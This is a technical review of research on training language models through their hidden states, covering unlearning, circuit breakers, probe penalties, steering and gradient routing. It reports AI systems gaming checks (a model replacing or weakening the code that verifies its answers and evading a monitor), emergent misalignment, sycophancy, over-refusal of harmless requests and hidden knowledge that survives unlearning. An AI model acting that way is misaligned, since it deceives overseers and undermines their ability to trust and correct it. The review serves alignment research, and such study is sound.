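The intervention library *pyvene* (2024) supports IIT on language models and demonstrates it on the eighth layer of GPT-2. But recent work on larger models mostly uses the swap for other purposes. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses it to train a mapping while keeping the model fixed, which makes the 2025 proof relevant.

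Models without this training can fail the swap test completely. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applies the test to a nine-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. In one case, the model had to add 3 to an intermediate value of 2. Copying in a hidden state from a problem with an intermediate value of 12 should have changed the answer to 15. Across 16 pairs of problems, eight layers and three positions, the model never gave the predicted answer. Each swap replaced the hidden state at only one token, so the model may have kept the value elsewhere or spread it over several tokens.

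The recent method most similar to IIT trains language models to report their own internal values. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models such as Llama-3.2-1B to state how active a particular neuron was at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, the reports mostly did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information that correlates with it.

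Tang and colleagues then made such replacements part of training:

total loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (change in ordinary predictions)

The replacement is a random number, whereas IIT uses a value from another input. The reports now followed the replacement values much better, particularly for neurons in the middle layers, and remained about as accurate on natural values. Making the reports depend on the neuron also made them more accurate on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali.

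The ability carried over to new word positions but not to neurons or layers left out of training, and covering more neurons or layers took more training data. When Tang and colleagues instead identified internal features by verbal descriptions, reports on new features were accurate only for natural values, which suggests that the model was again inferring the values from the text.

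## Losses that push unwanted content out of the hidden states

Developers can also use a loss on hidden states to remove unwanted content, such as knowledge about weapons or a habit of agreeing with the user. The usual loss has one term that changes the hidden states on unwanted text and another that keeps them the same on ordinary text. The loss can be low even if the unwanted content has only moved somewhere the loss doesn't measure.

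### Misdirecting hidden states to remove knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. It also proposed a way to make models forget such knowledge, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Let h(x) be the original model's hidden state for text x at one chosen layer, and h′(x) the corresponding state in the copy that training changes. The loss is

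total loss = ‖h′(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h′(x_retain) − h(x_retain)‖²

The first term of the loss pushes the hidden states on dangerous text towards c·u, where u is a random direction that stays fixed during training and c is a large number. The second term keeps the hidden states on harmless text close to their original values. Training adjusts only three layers. An earlier version of the method used a meaningful direction instead of a random one, the difference between the hidden states for "You are a novice at [topic]" and "You are an expert at [topic]".

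The texts to forget were biology papers and documents about computer security, and the texts to retain came from Wikipedia. The table shows scores before and after RMU. The first three tests measure accuracy, and random guessing would get 25% on each. MT-Bench rates the quality of conversations.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
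| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Some of the damage from RMU does not show in the MMLU average. Zephyr's scores held up in college biology and computer science but fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the material it was trained to forget. Retaining harmless texts on biology and security might have protected these subjects, but it could also have retaught the forgotten knowledge, so RMU worked better when the retained texts covered other topics.

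### Rerouting harmful text

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted this idea to stop a model in the middle of a harmful answer. Their method, representation rerouting, does not need a fixed target. It only requires the new hidden state on harmful text to be at a right angle to the original one:

total loss = a · max(0, cos(h′(x_harm), h(x_harm))) + b · ‖h′(x_ok) − h(x_ok)‖

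The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum stops training from pushing the cosine below zero. The weight a starts high and falls by half during training, while b rises from zero until the two are equal. Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. The harmful set contained harmful answers, and the harmless set contained ordinary conversations. For Llama-3, the harmless set also included examples of the model refusing harmful requests.

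The two losses differ in what they would remove if training satisfied them perfectly. Suppose two dangerous facts produce the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1). RMU would move both to the same point, so no probe at that layer could tell them apart. Rerouting could turn each by 90 degrees, to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3). Each new state would then have zero cosine similarity with its original, but turning the vectors back would recover the original states. Rerouting can therefore work while the information remains, as long as the later layers can't use it, and the results suggest that they mostly could not.

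| | Mistral-7B before | After | Llama-3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, average of ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Harmful requests answered, asked directly | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Average on six capability benchmarks | 65.4% | 65.4% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

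Capability fell by less than 1% on the benchmarks, which Zou and colleagues describe as the drawback, but Llama-3 also refused nearly three times as many harmless requests.

They also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping its answer whenever a probe flagged a harmful hidden state. On five of the tests, a linear probe reduced harmful answers from 80.6% to 19.0% for Mistral and from 32.6% to 9.0% for Llama-3. Rerouting reduced them to 11.2% and 3.1%, with about the same rate of wrongful refusals. The probe therefore gave most of the benefit without training the model on its hidden states, although nobody in these tests tried to evade it.

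Later evaluations, including *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024), suggest that RMU and rerouting are less robust than their original papers reported.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Several later methods change where RMU sends the hidden states. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets three targets side by side:

- RMU uses c·u for every text.
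- Adaptive RMU uses β‖h‖u, which scales the target to the length of the original hidden state h.
- A third version uses h + c·ε, where ε is random noise, so the original state remains part of the target.

Other methods try to limit the damage to knowledge the model should keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU changes hidden states without regard to which features it disturbs, which is a problem when dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) assumes that directions common to the representations of many texts are irrelevant to a particular fact. It finds these directions and removes them from the activations and gradients used in the update, so that training acts mostly on what is specific to the fact.

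RMU is still a standard baseline. A method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) scored lower than RMU on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher on MMLU, for both Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. But a model can score low on questions either because it has lost the knowledge or because it no longer gives it when asked.

Other researchers have used the same kind of loss to remove the influence of part of a prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, worked on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They wrote each question twice, once plainly and once with the user favouring a wrong answer. Their activation loss makes the model process the second version as it originally processed the first:

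loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h′(question with opinion) − h(plain question)‖²

The loss covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because including the others made training unstable. The method needs no sycophancy labels or probe, since the target is the model's own hidden state.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching hidden states would reduce sycophancy. While Gemma 2 2B read a question that included an opinion, they replaced its hidden states with those from the same question without the opinion. Replacing the states at every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%, but replacing them at layer 20 alone raised it only to 65%. When only one layer is replaced, the model can still attend to the opinion through the other layers as it writes its answer, which is a reason to doubt any loss that covers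 a single layer.

In four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the activation loss reduced sycophancy about as well as training the models to give the same answers to both versions, without lowering MMLU scores. Training on answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two losses, one on the values inside each layer's feed-forward network and one on which earlier tokens the model attends to. Averaged over five models, both beat training on answers in a test of sycophancy. The advantage didn't extend to other problems. Some Gemma models start to sound distressed when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Training on answers almost eliminated this in Gemma-3-27B, while all three losses on internal states made it worse. In another experiment, the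 feed-forward loss stopped the model from adopting harmful personas but also made its behaviour worse with harmless ones.

### A probe penalty for sycophancy

A probe gives a more specific target than a whole hidden state. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted one to a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The probe learned from about 400 labelled examples and reached 94% accuracy. They subtracted its sycophancy score S from the ordinary reward R:

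new reward = R − λS

Papadatos and Freedman trained only the probe. They had a language model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest new reward. Other researchers still cite their work as evidence that a probe penalty during training reduces sycophancy.

To measure sycophancy, Papadatos and Freedman asked for feedback on 300 poems and counted how often it became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem and when the user claimed to dislike it. For one model, the figures were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 percentage points. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero. As the number of answers to choose from increased, the gap grew when they chose by the ordinary reward and shrank when they added the penalty.

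This is good evidence that the probe can recognise less sycophantic answers, but the language model's weights never changed, so it could not have learned to evade the probe. In *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, Carneiro trained a model with a similar score in the reward. The score fell by more than one standard deviation, but sycophantic behaviour did not change significantly. This was a small student project with one model.

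### A probe penalty for toxicity

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* does differentiate the loss through a probe. It fine-tunes Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic online comments, as a developer might do with unfiltered data from social media, and tries to keep the model from becoming toxic itself:

total loss = next-token loss + λ × p_probe(h)

Here h is the average hidden state at layer 20, and p_probe is the probability of toxicity according to a frozen linear probe. The table shows how often the finished model wrote toxic replies and how well three kinds of probe could detect toxicity in its hidden states. The original model wrote toxic replies 22% of the time.

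| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, freshly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty made little or no difference to behaviour. Each figure comes from a single training run tested on 100 prompts, so a 3-point gap is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Raising λ as high as 1,000 with ten probes gave rates between 32% and 42%, with no consistent trend. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at about 34, so ordinary performance didn't get worse.

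Newly trained probes found toxicity as easily as before. This is unsurprising, because the next-token loss rewarded the model for predicting toxic comments, which is easier if the hidden states represent toxicity. The model could also lower the penalty without making toxicity harder to detect. If training moves every hidden state by the same amount against the probe's direction w, the reading w · h + b falls equally for toxic and harmless text. This lowers the penalty but leaves AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on how the readings are ranked. The training comments were all toxic, so the penalty did not discourage the same shift on harmless text. The paper suggests something like this happened, since moving the probe's threshold restored much of its accuracy.

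Using ten probes did not reduce toxicity any further. Each probe had learned from different examples, and their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. Toxicity can evidently be read along many directions, so penalizing ten of them leaves others available. Refitting the probe as the model changes addresses this problem more directly, and it reduced harmful answers in the experiments from ETH Zurich and Tübingen.

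The same paper reports more success when the probe was used only to choose which of the model's answers to prefer, with no gradient passing through it. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and 15% with ten, compared with 11% when an ordinary text classifier was used instead. New probes trained afterwards detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.926 in the model trained with one probe and 0.992 in the model trained with ten. Using more probes may therefore help keep toxicity detectable, though these were again single runs.

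### Telling removal from relocation

The simplest way to test whether the loss removed a property is to fit a new probe to the finished model, as Elazar and Goldberg did for writers' demographics. If the probe still detects the property, whether the training failed depends on its aim. A model may need to represent toxicity in order to avoid it, and a developer who wants to monitor the model benefits from a probe that still works. But if the aim was to remove knowledge, a successful probe shows that some of it remains.

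Failure to recover the content with a new probe is harder to interpret. *The WMDP Benchmark* trained linear probes on every layer after RMU, using half of the questions, and tested them on the other half. They did only slightly better than guessing. The paper interprets this as evidence that RMU does more than superficially hide the knowledge, but it also suggests that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because training changes only three layers. Both can be true, since the hidden states on dangerous text may no longer contain the answer even if the weights that could produce it remain.

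Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of the weights. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If θ is the model's weights and U is the unlearning procedure, then U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

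In other words, the weights after unlearning must give no information about which year is correct. Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. The retraining can't teach the remaining facts, so any that come back must still have been in the weights. As a check, they retrained a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, and it reached only 31% on those it was not shown. Their measure is

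recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU and two other methods, even though RMU had sharply lowered accuracy before the retraining. Applying RMU so aggressively that accuracy on other questions fell to 25% didn't prevent the recovery. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post on the released Zephyr model, reaches a similar conclusion.

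The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survives, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on questions with four options, a model that had forgotten everything would score 25% and still have a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which is still 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a high rate is that it survives, because training might hide each fact separately, and retraining on some facts would then not reveal the others.

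Researchers can test whether training has removed an unwanted behaviour by restoring part of the original computation and checking whether the behaviour returns. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) does this with models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, 99% of answers were harmless on one set of difficult prompts and 100% on another. Restoring the original model's choice of experts lowered these figures to 61% and 54%. The fine-tuning had worked partly by routing such prompts away from the experts that produced harmful answers, without repairing those experts. After training aimed at the experts themselves, harmless answers fell only from 100% on both sets to 94% and 96% in the same test.

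No comparable test exists yet for the probe penalties. Retraining on separate facts works as a test for knowledge, but sycophancy and toxicity don't divide into independent facts, and Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover capabilities. For these traits, the best available evidence combines the results of new probes at several layers with the model's behaviour on new prompts.

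## Editing hidden states during fine-tuning to control what is learned

Unwanted content is hard to remove once a model has learned it, so some researchers try to prevent the model from learning it during fine-tuning. They edit the hidden states while the model trains and remove the edit afterwards. The model trains on its ordinary loss, and unlike the rerouting losses, these edits set no target for the hidden states.

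### Lessons that come with the data

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a model trained on texts that solve mathematics problems in pirate speech. The model gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To see what a model learns from one such text, Goodfire compared the gradient at the hidden states with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Besides mathematics and pirate speech, the text strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So".

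Emergent misalignment is a more serious case. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this behavior disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

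The rate also depends on the model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier often avoids it.

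### Why deleting part of the gradient fails

The obvious way to teach mathematics without pirate speech is to remove the pirate directions from the gradient. Goodfire reports that this fails because the model finds another way to express the concept. A small example shows why. Let t be the strength of the unwanted trait in the hidden state and s some other feature that helps predict the same text. Both start at 0, and the model fits the text perfectly when t + s/2 = 1:

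loss = (t + s/2 − 1)²

If we delete the gradient for t, t stays at 0. But the loss is still 1, so training raises s to 2, where the loss is zero. If s is a second way to talk like a pirate, the model learns to talk like a pirate anyway.

Removing a persona's direction from the gradient had little effect in two experiments. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers written in an "evil" persona, and a language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. Removing the gradient's component along the evil direction, at every layer and token, changed the score only from 90.0 to 89.6. Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from the weight gradient of a 14-billion-parameter model, and 26.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal.

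Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient). Nanda makes the same point in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, where he expects an edit to hold more easily if the model has another acceptable way to fit the data. In the example, the outcome depends on whether s is a second route to the trait or the narrow skill that the developer wanted.

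Training pressure also matters for edits to weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models whose weights had been edited to suppress a behaviour. Later fine-tuning could restore the behaviour without undoing the edit, and restored it more when it pushed harder against the suppression.

### Projecting a concept out of the hidden states

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, blocks unwanted concepts. The developer first finds the directions in the hidden states that represent these concepts, then removes each hidden state's component along those directions during fine-tuning. Later layers never receive the concepts, so the model can't use them to fit the data and has to find another solution. After training, the developer runs the model without this edit. Nanda, who worked on CAFT, writes that it "seems to somewhat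 work".

Nadaf independently tested projection during training. He ran the original model on identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as careful, and derived a small set of persona directions from the differences between the hidden states. Much of this set was shared across four unrelated subjects. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting these directions out, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers to other questions from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

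However, the model no longer learned to give the bad advice either, and Nadaf's score for the narrow task fell from 0.90 to 0. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that makes all answers better aligned will lower it. He also suggests that giving reckless advice may be part of the persona he removed, which would have left the model no acceptable way to fit the data. The experiment shows that projection can block a persona, but not that the model can still learn the narrow task when it does.

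Projecting the same directions out of a model that had already learned the bad advice was much less effective, removing 36% of the misalignment.

### Adding the unwanted trait

Preventative steering does the opposite and adds the trait during training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. To get one, they collect answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, have the model read both sets, and subtract the average hidden states:

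v = mean h(trait) − mean h(opposite)

During fine-tuning, every hidden state at the chosen layer becomes h + εv, where ε sets the strength. After training, they remove the vector.

In the small example, adding ε to t changes the loss to (t + ε + s/2 − 1)². Gradient descent initially pushes t by 2(1 − ε). If t and s have the same learning rate, t ends at 0.8(1 − ε).

| ε | First push on t | t after training |
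|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.8 |

At ε = 1 the vector supplies everything needed to fit the text. The loss is zero, so training changes neither t nor s. This is the advantage over deleting the gradient, which leaves the loss high and lets s grow. At ε = 2 the vector supplies too much, and training moves t below its starting point to compensate. Steering away from the trait (ε = −1) makes the model learn more of it. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though with only one run per condition.

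In a real model, Grant and colleagues measured the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the hidden state. On evil training data, the cosine was 0.012, so training strengthened the trait. With the vector added at ε = 2, it was −0.021. After training, the model's evil score was 91.7 without the vector, 63.3 with ε = 1, 33.3 with ε = 2 and 2.8 with ε = 9. Random vectors of the same length gave almost no protection.

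Grant and colleagues also forced the sign of the gradient along the evil direction without adding any vector. Always pushing against the trait cut the score from 90.0 to 0.5, and always pushing towards it produced a score of 97.7 even on normal data. The sign therefore matters, although these forced updates damaged the model when they continued for more than one pass through the data. The sign doesn't explain the whole effect, because when they added the vector but deleted the gradient along it, the score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below 90.

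Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the same idea in terms of probabilities. Training on a reward r, with a penalty β for moving away from the original model π₀, has the ideal result

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the reward favours both helpful and sycophantic answers. Training then has to multiply each answer's probability by one factor for helpfulness and another for sycophancy. If a steering vector already supplies the sycophancy factor, the model only has to learn the helpfulness factor. This is called "explaining away" the concept. The same explanation applies to inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait and the developer removes that request after training.

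This account fits prompts better than vectors. If an edit explains part of the data, the loss should fall when the edit is present. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, inoculation prompts lowered the loss from 3.70 to 3.36, but the evil vector at ε = 2 raised it to 3.97. With the vector, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, close to where the push changed sign, as in the small example. Stronger vectors seem to protect the model by adding too much of the trait, so that training pushes against it.

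### What else the vector blocks

The small example also suggests that the vector can block useful learning. At ε = 1, the model learns nothing from the text, including any useful part that the vector happens to supply. Grant and colleagues tested for this with evil answers written entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training produced 99% capitals and training with ε = 2 produced 51%, so the vector blocked about half of a harmless habit along with most of the evil. Settings strong enough to stop the evil almost completely also stopped the capitals.

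Preventative steering preserves newly learned facts better than steering after training. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught a model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Preventative steering strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model to get the same reduction left accuracy at 37%.

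*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with several others on four datasets of subtly harmful answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, from one run each. "Broad" is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" is the share for questions on the subject of the training data.

| Training data | Broad, ordinary | Broad, steered | Narrow, ordinary | Narrow, steered |
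|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Broad misalignment fell by 96.6% on average. The model fully learned the narrow task only when the task was writing insecure code, perhaps because that depends less on an evil persona than giving harmful advice does. Its incomplete learning of the other tasks, such as giving bad legal advice, shows that the vector affects more than the broad misalignment it targets. A loss term that kept the hidden states close to those of the original model had almost no effect on misalignment.

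Mixing in harmless examples worked about as well. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much worse than an aligned model did. This cut broad misalignment by 94.3%, and the model still learned the narrow task, though it gave more incoherent answers than with steering. It's hard to see a strong reason to prefer the steering vector for supervised fine-tuning when such data are available.

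In reinforcement learning, adding the evil vector harmed performance. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at high strength. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text, so the vector distorts the data as well as the gradient. Inoculation prompting did not harm performance in this way.

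Standard capability tests can miss other side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to sycophancy and hallucination in three models. General knowledge scores stayed within five points in every series of tests, but the models' willingness to answer harmful requests changed a great deal. With the strongest hallucination vector, the success rate of attacks on one Qwen model dropped from 72% to 4%, while hallucination fell only from close to 100% to 77%. Much of the drop in attack success may come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data seem to have weakened in the first place. With the sycophancy vector, the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B rose slightly, from 8% to 12%.

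A model can also stop showing a trait on ordinary tests but still show it in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained with inoculation prompting passed standard evaluations but became misaligned again when the prompt contained certain cues. The study didn't cover preventative steering, but the two methods are similar enough that steered models should be tested the same way.

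### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted trait in weights that the developer later deletes, instead of supplying the trait from outside. An early use was removing dangerous knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for training data in which some harmful texts are mislabeled.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply it to reward hacking, where a model earns reward by cheating. They freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, "retain" and "forget". A monitor reads each answer that the model writes and flags the cheating it can recognise. If g is the gradient from one answer, the updates are:

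| | Retain neurons | Forget neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer not flagged | g | g |
| Answer flagged | 0 | 2g |

The doubling keeps the total pressure to learn the flagged behaviour about the same. Without it, the monitor would act as a mild penalty. Ward and colleagues also train the retain neurons alone on separate tasks that don't allow cheating, so that these neurons work without the forget neurons. After training, they delete the forget neurons.

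The monitor never changes the reward, so training does not reward the model for hiding its cheating. In one arithmetic game, Qwen3-8B had to return both its solution and the code that checks it. The monitor could detect only one trick, replacing the check with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues used the monitor to penalise flagged answers instead, the model stopped using that trick but removed a rule from the check in about 26% of its answers, which the monitor did not detect.

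With gradient routing, the model used the recognisable trick in up to 38% of answers during training. After the forget neurons were deleted, it cheated in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before training, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before. When both sets of neurons were updated on every answer and one set was then deleted, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the reduction depended on the routing and not just the deletion. Preventative steering reduced cheating less and left the model worse at the game. Inoculation prompting did as well as routing in a version where only half of the problems allowed cheating.

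It is less clear why the retain neurons don't learn the cheating that the monitor misses, since those answers update both sets. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a LessWrong post, gives the usual explanation, called absorption. Training on flagged answers builds features for cheating in the forget neurons. These features also help predict unflagged cheating, which leaves less for the retain neurons to learn. The forget neurons would then act like a steering vector, except that the model learns them during training. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. A simpler explanation for the arithmetic game is that once one trick earned the reward, training did little to push the model toward others.

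The LessWrong post also tests replacing the monitor's labels with steering vectors, so that the model's hidden states determine where each update goes. This worked only in unrealistic settings.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the fine-tuned model never did, whereas the original model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated about 30% of the time. This result comes from a single run, and ignoring an instruction isn't always desirable. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had similarly low cheating rates.

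Routing fails when the data contain no acceptable behavior to learn. In one version of a sorting task, a very small model tried to cheat on every problem, so there were no honest solutions for the reward to strengthen, and the retain neurons never learned to sort. A penalty did slightly better there because it made some honest attempts worthwhile. The forget neurons can also learn useful skills, since unflagged answers train both sets of neurons, and the developer then deletes those skills along with the cheating.

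## Rewarding a model with its own probes to reduce hallucination

Ward and colleagues kept their monitor's output out of the reward so that training wouldn't teach the model to hide its cheating. By contrast, Prasad and colleagues use a reading of hidden states as the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), targets hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact.

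A program can check a mathematical answer with very little computation. Checking a claim about someone's life takes a person or a language model with web search, and reinforcement learning needs millions of such checks. Probes take much less time and computation, and hidden states often contain signs that a claim is false even when the model writes it. Prasad and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why a model writes such claims. It may treat the task as one that allows invention, as fiction does. Earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the mechanisms that check facts may have little influence on those that write claims.

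### From a claim to a correction

The experiment used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and about 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma wrote about 84,000 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims in about 77,000 of these answers and looked them up on the web. Of 5 million claims, it labelled 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and found too little information on the rest. The average answer contained 65 claims, of which 15 were false.

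Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on Gemini's labels. All of them read Gemma's hidden states at layer 20, layer 30 or both.

- The localisation probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which marks where claims begin and end.
- The classification probe gives each claim a probability of being false. A claim that scores 0.7 or more counts as flagged.
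- The correction probe and the retraction probe predict whether an attempt to deal with a flagged claim succeeds.

These probes are small neural networks with attention, not linear classifiers. Hewitt and Liang warned that a large probe may learn the task itself, but this matters less here because a reward has to be accurate but doesn't have to show what Gemma uses.

After a flagged claim, Gemma writes a short continuation that maintains the claim, corrects it with a specific fact, or retracts it without replacing it. The untrained model maintained 39% of the claims that Gemini had labelled false. Only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing. The correction and retraction probes learned from Gemini's grades for about 630,000 of these attempts.

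### What the reward pays for

The reward for a correction is roughly a product:

reward = L × S × p

L is 1 if the text is legible and reads as a natural continuation of the answer. S is 1 if the text addresses the flagged claim and gives a specific replacement. A frozen copy of Gemma judges both from the text. The third factor, p, is the correction probe's probability that the correction succeeds. The actual reward differs slightly from the product L × S × p. An illegible or overlong text gets a reward of −0.2, p is kept between 0.1 and 0.95, and a correction that fails a stricter test of specificity gets at most 0.65.

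The reward for a retraction is about 0.65 × (p − λ), where p comes from the retraction probe. The value of λ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of attempts and falls when they make up less. If λ is 0.2 and a retraction's p is 0.9, the reward is 0.65 × 0.7, or about 0.46, so attempting a correction is better for the model only if the correction's p is above 0.46.

The table shows what happened to the false claims that the probes caught, averaged over three training runs.

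| Training step | Fixed | Correctly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% |

The model first learned to retract claims, which was the easy way to earn a reward, and corrected fewer of them than before. Corrections increased only after λ had made retractions less rewarding. The balance between retractions and corrections therefore depends heavily on the 40% target, not just on the probes.

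The published rules reward only corrections and retractions. Before training, Gemma kept about 38% of the correct claims that the classification probe had wrongly flagged, but after training it kept almost none of them.

### Why a reward differs from a loss

The penalties for toxicity and harmfulness described earlier differentiated a loss through the probe, but a reward works differently. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and r(y) the reward for that text. The average reward is

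J = Σ π(y) r(y)

If r(y) is a fixed number for each text, only π(y) depends on the model's weights. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

This is the average, over texts the model writes, of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability, so the trainer can estimate it from samples. RLFR samples 32 attempts for each flagged claim and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, which makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The formula uses the value r(y) that the probe supplies, but not its derivative.

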